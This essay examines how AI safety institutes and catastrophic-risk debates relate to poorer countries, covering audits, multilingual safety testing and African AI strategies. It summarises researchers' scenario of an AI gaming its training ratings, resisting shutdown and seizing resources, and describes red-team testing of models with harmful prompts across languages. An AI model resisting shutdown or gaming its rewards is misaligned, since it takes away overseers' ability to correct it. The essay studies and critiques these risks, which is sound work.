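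Suppose an institute in London tests a new model before release and correctly finds that it gives no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks. A hospital in northern Ethiopia then uses the model to translate notes for its patients into Tigrinya. A woman with gonorrhoea reads that she has diabetes, so she changes her diet and doesn't warn her partner. A man reads that his drip contained insecticide and refuses the next dose. The institute missed these errors because it didn't test the model's translations into Tigrinya.

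If the model made the same mistake with a Tigrinya-speaking refugee in a Swedish hospital, the hospital could probably call an interpreter, the patient could complain to a health regulator, and a newspaper might print the story. Orembo also argues that safety rules tend to be written for countries with working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press that can expose failures. A company's transparency report achieves nothing in a country without these institutions, because it is useful only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

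The example also blurs Orembo's distinction. Orembo lists language failures among the deployment risks, but a mistranslation is a fault in the model, and anyone with access to the model and a Tigrinya speaker could find it as easily in London as in Ethiopia. Credit scoring is different, because finding out whom a system wrongly rejects requires data about local borrowers. Language failures are therefore the reported harms that the institutes could most easily address.

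### How unequal is the harm?

The United Nations panel finds that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of dependence, weak infrastructure, and gaps in data that make systems work worse there. The panel, which also warns about people losing control of AI, wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, instead of the model alone. This is close to Orembo's position.

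Orembo also attributes to the panel a warning that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. The panel's report makes a slightly different point, that data gaps reduce performance in local contexts and that AI is not ready for high-stakes use until people have adapted and tested it for the local language and culture. Performance can be worse without being less predictable. A translator that always confuses two diseases is dangerous but predictable, and a hospital that knew about the error could work around it.

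The panel's finding is mainly about vulnerability and does not rest on a count of injuries. The panel acknowledges that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, so the evidence needed for such a count is scarcest in poorer countries. It also reports that people in the Global South use AI far less than people in the North. Ireri and colleagues divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In those terms, poorer countries are currently less exposed to most AI products but more vulnerable to each failure, so their total harm could be higher or lower than that of richer countries. Electronic waste and mineral mining are exceptions, since they can harm a country that hardly uses AI. The claim that poorer countries suffer more harm is therefore better supported for each use of AI than for the total, although the total will grow as more people in those countries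 use it.

The panel also has some encouraging evidence. One healthcare assistant in a national health app was 93% accurate in the first assessment of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign system. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to a clinical tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. Developers can evidently fix poor performance in a smaller language when they work on it.

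### What a few audits found

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) tried to count audits of AI systems in poorer countries. They define an audit as a structured, independent assessment of the training data, behaviour or effects of a particular system, in use or nearly so, that produces documented findings. This includes audits that clients commission and audits that outsiders initiate, but excludes journalism, advocacy and surveys of how ready a country is for AI.

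Researchers found fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and about ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, often without being able to establish whether an agency still uses them.

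The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the audits cover five regions and include commercial face and speech recognition in India, while the 234 algorithms are all in one region's public sector. The list of Latin American cases also includes two audits that the clients never released, so the public record there is even smaller than the list. There is no matching count for rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Britain had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many audits were done. They also report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's law on hiring algorithms published the audit it requires. The count is good evidence that audits are rare in poorer countries, but it doesn't show how much rarer they are than elsewhere.

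Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a stake in the subject. They write for Eticas, which carried out three of the audits they describe, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They want funders to make independent evaluation compulsory, which would mean more work for organisations like theirs. However, they give enough detail about their audits' findings for readers to judge some of the results.

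The most detailed audit covers a system in an unnamed South American country that scores 3.9 million children for local childhood offices. It uses 280 variables from seven government sources, such as census and criminal records. Officials describe the score as the risk that a child's rights will be violated. The model actually predicts whether the child will enter a programme that separates them from their family. The developers chose this target from five candidates because it was the easiest to predict. It therefore leaves out mistreated children whom the agency never noticed.

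The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of performance. This means that, given one child who was later separated from their family and one who was not, the model gives the first a higher risk score 94% of the time. The measure is a poor guide to how accurate the alerts sent to caseworkers are. The system flags the 5% of children with the highest scores. Only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated from their families, and the system flags 73% of them. For every 100,000 children, that works out roughly as follows.

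| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

About 4% of the alerts concern a child who is later separated, and the model misses 81 of the 300 children who are separated. Some of the other flagged children may also need help, but a caseworker who has heard the figure "94%" probably expects a much more reliable model.

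The audit also found that the model predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for other children, even though the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status. Other variables presumably carried much of the same information. The developers also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, but the system still scores them. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

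Eticas published its audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital. They found that the system is designed to overpredict danger so that it misses fewer patients, but works less well for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right for 68% of the men it flagged and only 39% of the women, and it was also more likely to miss a woman who was in danger. Records from one hospital can't show how the system performs at the other 39 or so hospitals that used it.

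Eticas found significant risks in all thirteen of its lighter assessments of systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. The fixes were often cheap. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, they included removing farmers' identities from the data before its release.

Neither the child-welfare model nor Robot Laura is a frontier model, so an institute could test frontier models thoroughly for weapons risk and learn nothing about either system. The harm would have been the same if nobody had built a frontier model. The colonial reading only partly fits the child-welfare case. An academic centre on another continent helped develop the model and an international institution funded it, but a national government decided to use it on its own citizens.

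Galdon Clavell and Magaard nevertheless criticise the safety institutes' mandate for covering only frontier models. Their evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which they treat as the work of the institutes' network and describe as focused on frontier risks. The report is doubtful evidence about the institutes, because about three times as many governments supported it as belong to the network, and it also discusses data work in poorer countries. The network's own joint tests are a better guide to what the institutes do.

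### Testing in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Singapore's institute led in the months before February 2025. Nine members of the network, including Kenya, tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on about 700 prompts. Some prompts were harmless, while others were requests for help with, for example, money laundering, violence, plagiarism or finding private information. The testers translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. This produced over 6,000 new prompts, though the translation was only partial for some languages. The testers used another AI model to assess whether each answer was relevant and safe, and people who knew the language checked its assessments.

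On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models' safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, although every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. But on privacy, English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

Kenya's testers also noticed failures that had more to do with competence than with safeguards. The models often mixed Kiswahili with English or answered entirely in English, and sometimes repeated the question or answered a different one. When asked what to do after a hacker got into an online tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions. This mistake is far from catastrophic, but it is the kind of failure Orembo has in mind.

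The exercise also showed why testing in many languages is expensive. The judging model's ratings differed from the human checkers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Telugu (15%) and Japanese (18.9%). An institute therefore can't rely on AI alone to mark the answers. It needs fluent speakers who also know the local law. Canada's testers found that some prompts about copying T. S. Eliot's poems no longer tested for anything illegal, because his copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

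A larger problem is that the exercise translated the prompts but mostly kept the original ideas about what could go wrong. The prompts came from existing sets by Meta, an AI industry consortium and a Japanese research institute. A Kenyan team that started from scratch would probably have included mobile money scams, which the United Nations panel gives as an example of misuse that foreign safeguards may not fit. None of the five categories covered wrong answers to honest medical questions, so the same exercise in Tigrinya would probably have missed the confusion of antibiotics with insecticides. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting the prompts to each culture. They ran the full test only once in most languages, with few checkers, and both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models.

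The network has run other joint tests unrelated to weapons. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried a shared method on a Llama model, using mathematics and reading tests and a benchmark in fourteen languages, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a later exercise with AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for LLM evaluations across global languages* mentions a challenge that Singapore organised, in which participants looked for failures across Asia-Pacific languages and cultures.

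AI safety institutes look at fraud and leaked personal data, which people in poorer countries report, as well as at catastrophes. It is fairer to criticize the institutes for testing models and simple agents but not the systems that ministries, banks and hospitals build with those models and agents.

### Does a specialised body have to cover every harm?

Defenders of the institutes can reply that every regulator leaves some harms out. A nuclear inspectorate isn't failing because it ignores road accidents, even though cars kill far more people. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and access to unreleased models, which are little help in auditing a welfare system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the institutes' average budget at $10 million and their staff at a few dozen people, which would be too little to cover every harmful use of AI. The network's members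 seem to agree, since at their December 2025 meeting in San Diego they confirmed a change of mandate towards the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard answer that rich countries have other kinds of scrutiny beneath the institutes, while most poorer countries have nothing else. The nuclear comparison partly supports them. A nuclear inspectorate can ignore cars only because somebody else sets speed limits, and a government that employed nuclear inspectors but no traffic police would have its priorities wrong.

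They exaggerate slightly, though, because most poorer countries have no AI safety institute either, and some have other ways to check a system. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups challenged the city's use of facial recognition to find fugitives in court. Technical experts appointed for the case found that officials had used the system to look up more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. In Chile, GobLab, a university group, has worked with public agencies to assess more than a dozen of their models for bias and transparency.

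A country's own government is often part of the reason that scrutiny is missing. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access to it. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI by 2028, and its own government chose to put less than 0.5% of that, or at most $21 million, toward oversight and governance.

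The absence of other bodies is therefore a good reason to create them, but a poor reason to widen the remit of institutes in London or Washington. British officials have no authority over a South American childhood office, and critics of digital colonialism are unlikely to want them to have it. The case for a wider remit is stronger for institutes in poorer countries. Kenya's institute is unlikely to match the American one at testing for weapons risk, and Kenyans benefit from the American tests anyway, so its staff might do more good by checking the AI systems that Kenyan banks and hospitals use. But Kenya would then still rely on other countries' assurances about frontier models, and Pakistan complained in Geneva about this kind of reliance.

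Language tests are an exception, because institutes in rich countries can run them without anyone else's permission. An institute that already has a model and a method needs only a few Tigrinya speakers to find out whether the model confuses antibiotics with insecticides. If the developer corrects the error, patients in both Ethiopia and Sweden benefit.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

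Some critics make the more serious accusation that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from the people whom AI is harming now. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a colonial version of the charge, arguing that wealthy people's framing of AI as an existential risk increases investment in the digital economy "with colonial injustices as collaterals". It accepts that existential risk should not be dismissed, but objects to treating it as the most important risk.

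The charge depends on several claims all being true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a version in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distracts people from present harms. It replies that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

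In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present problems, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for each group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much impact it would have.

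The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

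These results are good evidence that reading about one risk does not simply make people worry less about another. When the University of Zurich announced the findings, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

All the participants lived in the United States or, in half of the second experiment, Britain, and they joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had probably already seen plenty of coverage of biased algorithms and misinformation, so five headlines were unlikely to make them forget it. In a country where the press rarely investigates local AI systems, people may know less about present harms, and stories about extinction could displace more of what they do know. The stories could also have even less effect there,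 because people who have just lost a loan to a faulty algorithm know about the harm from experience. The American and British answers can't settle which is right. They also can't show what years of coverage about extinction would do, since participants rated the risks after reading a handful of headlines.

The crowding out that matters most to poorer countries would happen in budgets and offices, where no survey of the public could measure it. A minister can worry equally about pandemics and unfair welfare decisions and still fund work on only one of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less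 visible.

This kind of crowding out is more likely inside a small government than between countries. If Britain closed its institute, the money probably wouldn't go to audits in Nairobi. But Kenya has few officials who can evaluate a model, and when one of them spends a week on a joint exercise, that leaves less time to examine a lender's scoring system. On the other hand, Kenya's testers examined those Kiswahili answers through a network that governments founded largely out of concern about frontier AI, and they can use what they learned to test a health chatbot. A researcher could find out which effect is larger by comparing what Kenya's regulators worked on before and after the country joined the network in 2024.

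## Would an AI catastrophe spare poorer countries, and who defines catastrophe?

The time Kenyan officials give to frontier models is worthwhile only if an AI catastrophe could reach Kenya. It almost certainly could, since a pathogen released in Europe or America would spread to Africa, and losing control of a sufficiently powerful system would endanger people everywhere. It is less clear that how researchers and companies in rich countries define "catastrophe" covers what people in poorer countries have most reason to fear.

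### Six reasons to worry

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poorer countries should try to influence the most powerful systems while companies are still developing them. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable mental work and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In December 2024, they expected such systems within five to ten years. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, and also worked on Ireri and colleagues' case for Africa-centred testing.

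Their economic argument starts with how many poorer countries have grown, which is by selling cheap labour, first in factories and later in call centres and IT services. If software can do the work for less, a firm in Ohio has no reason to send it to Manila, and better robots could remove the reason to send factory work abroad too. The exporting country would lose income, while the profits from automation would go mostly to the countries that own the AI. This could ruin millions of families and still fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophe, because no single incident would have caused the harm.

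War is the next worry. Autonomous weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, which removes one of the main political deterrents to starting a war, and they let small groups carry out attacks that used to require trained troops. AI could also help people design biological weapons. Some researchers doubt that armed groups in poorer countries will have the money or knowledge to get the best systems. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers often arm the sides they favour, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have allegedly done in Sudan, that smugglers can supply commercial systems, and that prices fall over time. Their reply is convincing because drones have already spread in these ways.

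A dictator needs informers, censors and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order. Software that did their jobs would not refuse out of conscience, and it could watch everybody at once. Abungu and colleagues think that courts and civil society groups in many poorer countries are too weak to resist this kind of repression, and they cite reports that governments such as Uganda's and Zimbabwe's already use AI to monitor critics. The idea of digital colonialism fits this case badly, as it does the case of imported police cameras, because the victims' own rulers would be doing the harm.

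The evidence about manipulation is weaker. Surveys have found that people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and Abungu and colleagues suggest that less education makes people easier to mislead. But the education studies they cite cover misinformation in general, so they can't show who would be misled by a persuasive chatbot.

Their fifth reason is that AI could deepen the dominance of Western culture, because developers train models mostly on Western text and then adjust them according to Western judgements. They doubt that further training on local data would help much, since it would leave the model's foundations in place. But they also cite a study that found much more secular values in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-3 and attributed the difference to training on human feedback. If late training can change a model's apparent values that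 much, a Kenyan or Indonesian developer with access to the model could presumably change them again.

Finally, AI might kill very large numbers of people, possibly everyone. The people who rate a model's answers during training make mistakes, and the model may learn to earn high ratings in ways nobody intended. Game-playing systems have won by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. Abungu and colleagues fear that a far more capable system with a badly chosen goal would resist shutdown, acquire resources and eventually disempower the people who might interfere with it. They consider mass death in poorer countries particularly unjust when other countries built the technology and took most of the benefit. They also point out that many communities in the Global South have their own traditions of care for future generations, so concern about extinction is not only a Western one.

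This last danger would threaten a country however good its courts or schools were. The other five depend much more on local weaknesses, so a government could in principle reduce them at home. Abungu and colleagues doubt that it would achieve much. People could use a virtual private network to get round a ban on a dangerous model, as Chinese internet users do with their government's firewall, and the data centres running the model might be in another country. They also wrote that they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. They seem to have overlooked Brazil's data protection authority, which had ordered Meta five months earlier to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, but Brazil has a much larger market than most countries.

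They therefore advise governments to appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, include its risks in national policy, and form coalitions that can pressure the companies and Western governments.

### Where would the victims live?

Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic killed the same share of people in every country. About 1.4 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people live in countries that the World Bank classed as high-income in 2025. The other 6.9 billion would account for 83% of the deaths, whatever the death rate. Grouping China with the rich countries, because it also builds frontier AI, lowers the figure to about 66%.

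Real disasters kill people unevenly. If the death rate outside high-income countries is k times the rate inside them, the share of the dead who live outside is:

6.9k / (6.9k + 1.4)

| Death rate outside high-income countries, compared with inside (k) | Share of the dead outside |
|---|---|
| one fifth | 50% |
| half | 71% |
| the same | 83% |
| twice | 91% |
| five times | 96% |

Poorer countries have fewer intensive care beds, run short of oxygen sooner and usually get vaccines later, all of which raise k. In 2006 Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that a flu like that of 1918 would have killed 62 million people if it had struck in 2004, 96% of them in the developing world. The formula gives about the same share when k is five.

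Covid-19 turned out differently. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused 14.9 million excess deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. About 85% of them were outside high-income countries, where about the same share of the world's population lives. Low-income countries had roughly 9% of the population but 4% of the deaths, although many of them record deaths poorly. Covid mostly killed old people, and the poorest countries have young populations, which seems to have offset much of the effect of weak hospitals. The poorest countries would not have that advantage against an engineered pathogen that killed children as readily as old people.

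For a cyberattack, k could be above or below one. A speaker in the webinar transcript *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (Brookings, 2025) warned that defensive AI tools will be too expensive for much of Southeast Asia. But a village that pumps its water by hand has less to lose than a city whose water supply depends on software. For extinction, k is exactly one because everyone dies.

In this example, most of the deaths are in poorer countries mainly because most people live there. People in rich countries would have to die at about five times the rate of everyone else to make up half the dead, so the conclusion holds even if we are very uncertain about hospitals. It depends much more on the disaster being worldwide. If hackers shut down the American power grid for a month, nearly all the deaths would be in the United States.

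The 83% is also easy to misread as a measure of vulnerability. When k is one, a Kenyan and a Canadian are in equal danger, and most victims live in poorer countries only because most people do. That alone gives those countries a large stake in preventing worldwide disasters, but it isn't evidence of how likely such disasters are.

### Who gets to call something existential?

The companies' thresholds for catastrophic harm start at thousands of deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives as its example several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. A disaster that killed everyone in Tuvalu, roughly 10,000 people, would meet the companies' thresholds but fall far short of several million deaths.

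Critics of the concept of existential risk may be arguing that extinction matters less than the people who study it believe, that other harms deserve the same label, or that a few people shouldn't decide how much risk everyone else must accept. Many argue for all three, although an argument that supports one may not support the others.

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon of AI terms, Singh and Vale mainly want the label "existential" to apply more widely. Like Ireri and colleagues, they treat a society's exposure and vulnerability as part of the risk, so what is existential for a society depends partly on how exposed and vulnerable it is. On this view, AI could threaten the existence of some populations long before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

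The reasoning is sound, but Singh and Vale's examples don't support the conclusion that present harms are already of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those predicted from superintelligence. They say rich countries mostly use autonomous weapons against people in poorer ones, and cite a United Nations report about such weapons in Libya. But forces allied with Libya's own government used those drones, which were Turkish, against a rival army. Singh and Vale also expected chatbots to replace call centre workers and leave many people in places like the Philippines without an income. The Philippine outsourcing industry instead grew from about 1.3 million workers in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024. Newer systems may still cause the job losses they expected, but even mass unemployment is different from the destruction of a people. Their third example, electronic waste, poisons workers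 and soil in places like Ghana, but AI is only one source of it.

The critics make a stronger case when they use the field's own definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped the study of existential risk, counts extinction as only one kind of existential catastrophe. Another is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches its technological peak in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Singh and Vale propose including a future in which humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a friendly one, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery in poorer countries in the process. That future should count if the misery were permanent, but poverty has fallen in many countries, so it isn't obviously beyond repair. The unshakeable dictatorships that Abungu and colleagues fear are a better candidate, because the technology that created them would also help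 to keep them in place.

### Worlds that have already ended

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world popular writers on extinction and global catastrophe expect to end. *On Wor(l)ds and Pandemics* gives the example of smallpox, which helped to destroy the world of the Taíno, the first Caribbean people to meet European invaders. For them, the disease was as global as Covid-19 was for everyone in 2020. Forced labour and violence had already killed much of the population of Hispaniola when smallpox arrived in 1518. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, which is about climate change, similarly describes Black, Indigenous and other activists of colour as people who grew up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds".

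This history is a good reason to call the destruction of a society "existential" even when humanity survives, but it is no reason to think extinction matters less. The Taíno had no defence against the diseases and weapons that strangers brought from a place they had never heard of, and many people who study engineered pathogens fear something similar for everybody. If anything, the history makes that fear seem more plausible.

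Mitchell and Chaudhury also claim that the literature aims to secure white futures. One piece of evidence they cite is a 2008 proposal by the American economist Robin Hanson to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who could rebuild society after a disaster. They read this as a plan to imprison and enslave people of colour. Hanson replies in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire such people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He also asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

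Hanson is right that slavery is a strange reading of the passage. But the passage does treat foraging mainly as a first step back towards industry, without considering whether foragers would want to return to it, so Mitchell and Chaudhury overstated a fair criticism. Neither point bears on how likely a catastrophe is. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among theorists who consider apocalyptic politics dangerous, and notes that other theorists have recently begun to defend such politics.

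### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), who worked at two leading centres for the study of existential risk, in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk*. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach. Its adherents believe the future could contain vast numbers of technologically enhanced people with better lives than ours, that morality requires maximising total well-being, and that protecting this future can therefore matter more than helping people now.

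Under Bostrom's original definition, failing to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will come to exist, or 10^52 people on average. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10^-20) would then save 10^32 lives on average, vastly more than ending malaria forever would.

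Few people think this way. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a broad group that includes total utilitarians. In another, of a transhumanist association's members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be true, but they think it is reckless to let a small, unrepresentative group build its values into research that affects everybody.

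They suggest that most people would agree extinction should be avoided, and that disagreement begins over which futures are worth protecting. Catastrophic-risk institutions mostly keep to what people agree on. For example, someone who cares only about people alive today can support SB 53 without reservation. Much of this criticism therefore applies to the philosophy that inspired some of the institutions' supporters, not to the institutions themselves.

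The question of who defines catastrophe does matter when somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. People who hope technology will overcome the limits of human biology may see slower progress as a danger, while others see danger in speed. No test of a model's capabilities can settle that disagreement, and Cremer and Kemp conclude that it calls for collective decisions. This political argument would hold without any colonial history. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* made a similar complaint in 2000 about physics experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Scientists had used their own personal criteria to decide what chance of disaster was acceptable, and people in New York, where one of the machines stood, had no more say than people in Nairobi.

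History matters more when the measures meant to prevent a catastrophe are also dangerous. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from destroying civilisation with a cheap new weapon, and Cremer and Kemp worry that an authoritarian state would misuse it. The worry is greater in countries where courts can't restrain the police. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, mentions pre-emptive military action as another extreme measure that fear of extinction could be used to justify. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, so Iraqis have reason to ask who would judge the evidence for any such action in future.

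Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori speaker at the Brookings event who was then a master's student in Australia, said that "the very idea of safety has been colonized" and asked who was to be kept safe, and from what. He described the AI safety movement as a kind of theology whose followers warn of digital gods while seas rise around Pacific islands and data centres use up water and power.

Rising seas threaten Tuvalu's existence as a country, but AI has contributed little to the rise. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Kereopa-Yorke also gave no reason to think that warnings about future systems are false. His questions do show that "safe" is incomplete until someone specifies who is protected and from what, and that Pacific islanders rarely get to specify this.

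Later in the discussion, Kereopa-Yorke raised a danger much closer to catastrophic risk. He argued that if a country's people come to understand the world through foreign AI, another power controls its "cognitive infrastructure", and the country may never recover. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, on the same panel, defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow as the systems improve. Her definition can include his worry about dependence as well as pandemics, without treating every present harm as existential.

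### What African governments write about AI risk

African governments seldom discuss catastrophic AI risk, even though poorer countries have so many potential victims. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African governments and the African Union made between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of the African Union and a number of countries, which they give as twelve in the introduction but thirteen in the method and results.

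The researchers read each document in full. They coded each strategy for its overall tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how specific its plans were. They sorted governments' public statements into those that mainly promoted AI, those that mainly stressed its governance, and those that balanced the two. Every strategy strongly emphasized development, but attention to safety varied widely.

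| Attention to safety in the national strategy | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

A government's published documents can differ from its leaders' public statements. Ethiopia's strategy scores fairly well, but its statements score low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

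Where governments did discuss safety, they focused on what Iluobe and Selvan call proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, cybercrime and privacy breaches. Governments said very little about structural risks, which include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the erosion of democracy, and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals.

This finding depends partly on the categories. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems, which Iluobe and Selvan classify as proximate risks. Yet data colonialism is largely a complaint about dependence on powerful foreign companies, which is close to their own description of a structural risk. If they had coded it as structural, Kenya would count as a government that worries about long-term concentrations of power and describes them in the language of colonialism. The categories also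 have no obvious place for an AI-assisted pandemic. Iluobe and Selvan do not report checking whether two readers would code the same document alike, and they excluded some statements because of language barriers. Their broad finding that governments rarely mention loss of control is still credible, because a reader would be unlikely to miss a passage about it.

They consider whether safety is a luxury, because governments short of clinics, schools and electricity give those their attention first. They find this explanation incomplete because some AI harms, such as disinformation, have already arrived. But African governments do discuss those harms, so their presence can't explain the silence about long-term risks. There is a better objection to the luxury explanation in the table. Ethiopia and Rwanda are among the poorest countries in the sample and give safety a fair amount of attention,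 while Egypt is much richer and gives it little.

Their other explanation is that large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent, and benefit when governments see AI mainly as an opportunity. This is plausible, but Iluobe and Selvan rely on research about the firms' influence in general and don't show that a company changed any of these strategies. Outside influence can also lead governments to focus on risk. Britain brought Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda to Bletchley to discuss catastrophic risk, and all three pay more attention than average to safety in their strategies.

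Scarcity more plausibly explains why long-term risks in particular are neglected. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of Africa's population of just over 1.5 billion would kill about 150 million people, or 250 times malaria's yearly toll of about 600,000. If the chance of such a catastrophe were below 1 in 250 each year, malaria would kill more Africans on average. Experts disagree widely about that chance. But even a health minister who thought it was higher could reduce malaria deaths by buying mosquito nets, and would have no comparable way to make an AI laboratory in San Francisco more careful.

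A lack of influence may explain more of the silence in African strategies than either poverty or lobbying. A country benefits from safer models whether or not it helped make them safer, so every government without a frontier developer has a reason to leave the work to others. Portugal has the same incentive as Senegal, and comparing African strategies with those of small European countries would show whether the silence is particularly African. The coalitions that Abungu and colleagues recommend are a sensible response. Senegal alone has little influence over an American company, but the African Union has 55 members, whose citizens are nearly a fifth of the people a worldwide catastrophe would endanger.

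## Does restricting dangerous AI models make poorer countries more dependent?

Most victims of a worldwide AI catastrophe would be in poorer countries, so those countries have good reason to want dangerous models kept away from attackers. But a company that keeps a model from attackers usually keeps it from most of the world's defenders too. This happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software security flaws. Its limited release probably made people safer even in countries that could not use it, but it also left those countries relying on American organisations for some of their protection. In June the US government cut off foreign users altogether.

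### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Because Anthropic expected other AI developers to build similar models soon, it gave the Preview first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

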